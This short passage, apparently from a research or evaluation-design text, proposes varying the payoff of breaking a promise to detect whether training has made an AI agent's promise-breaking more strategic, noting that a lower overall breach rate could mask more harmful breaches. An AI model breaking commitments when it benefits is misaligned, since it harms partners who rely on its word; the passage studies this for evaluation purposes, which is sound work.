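The researcher should also vary how much the agent gains by breaking its promise. If the base model breaks promises at about the same rate whatever the gain, while the trained version breaks them mainly when it benefits, then later training has made the breaches more strategic. A lower overall rate of broken promises could hide this change, because the remaining breaches might harm a partner more than those that training removed.
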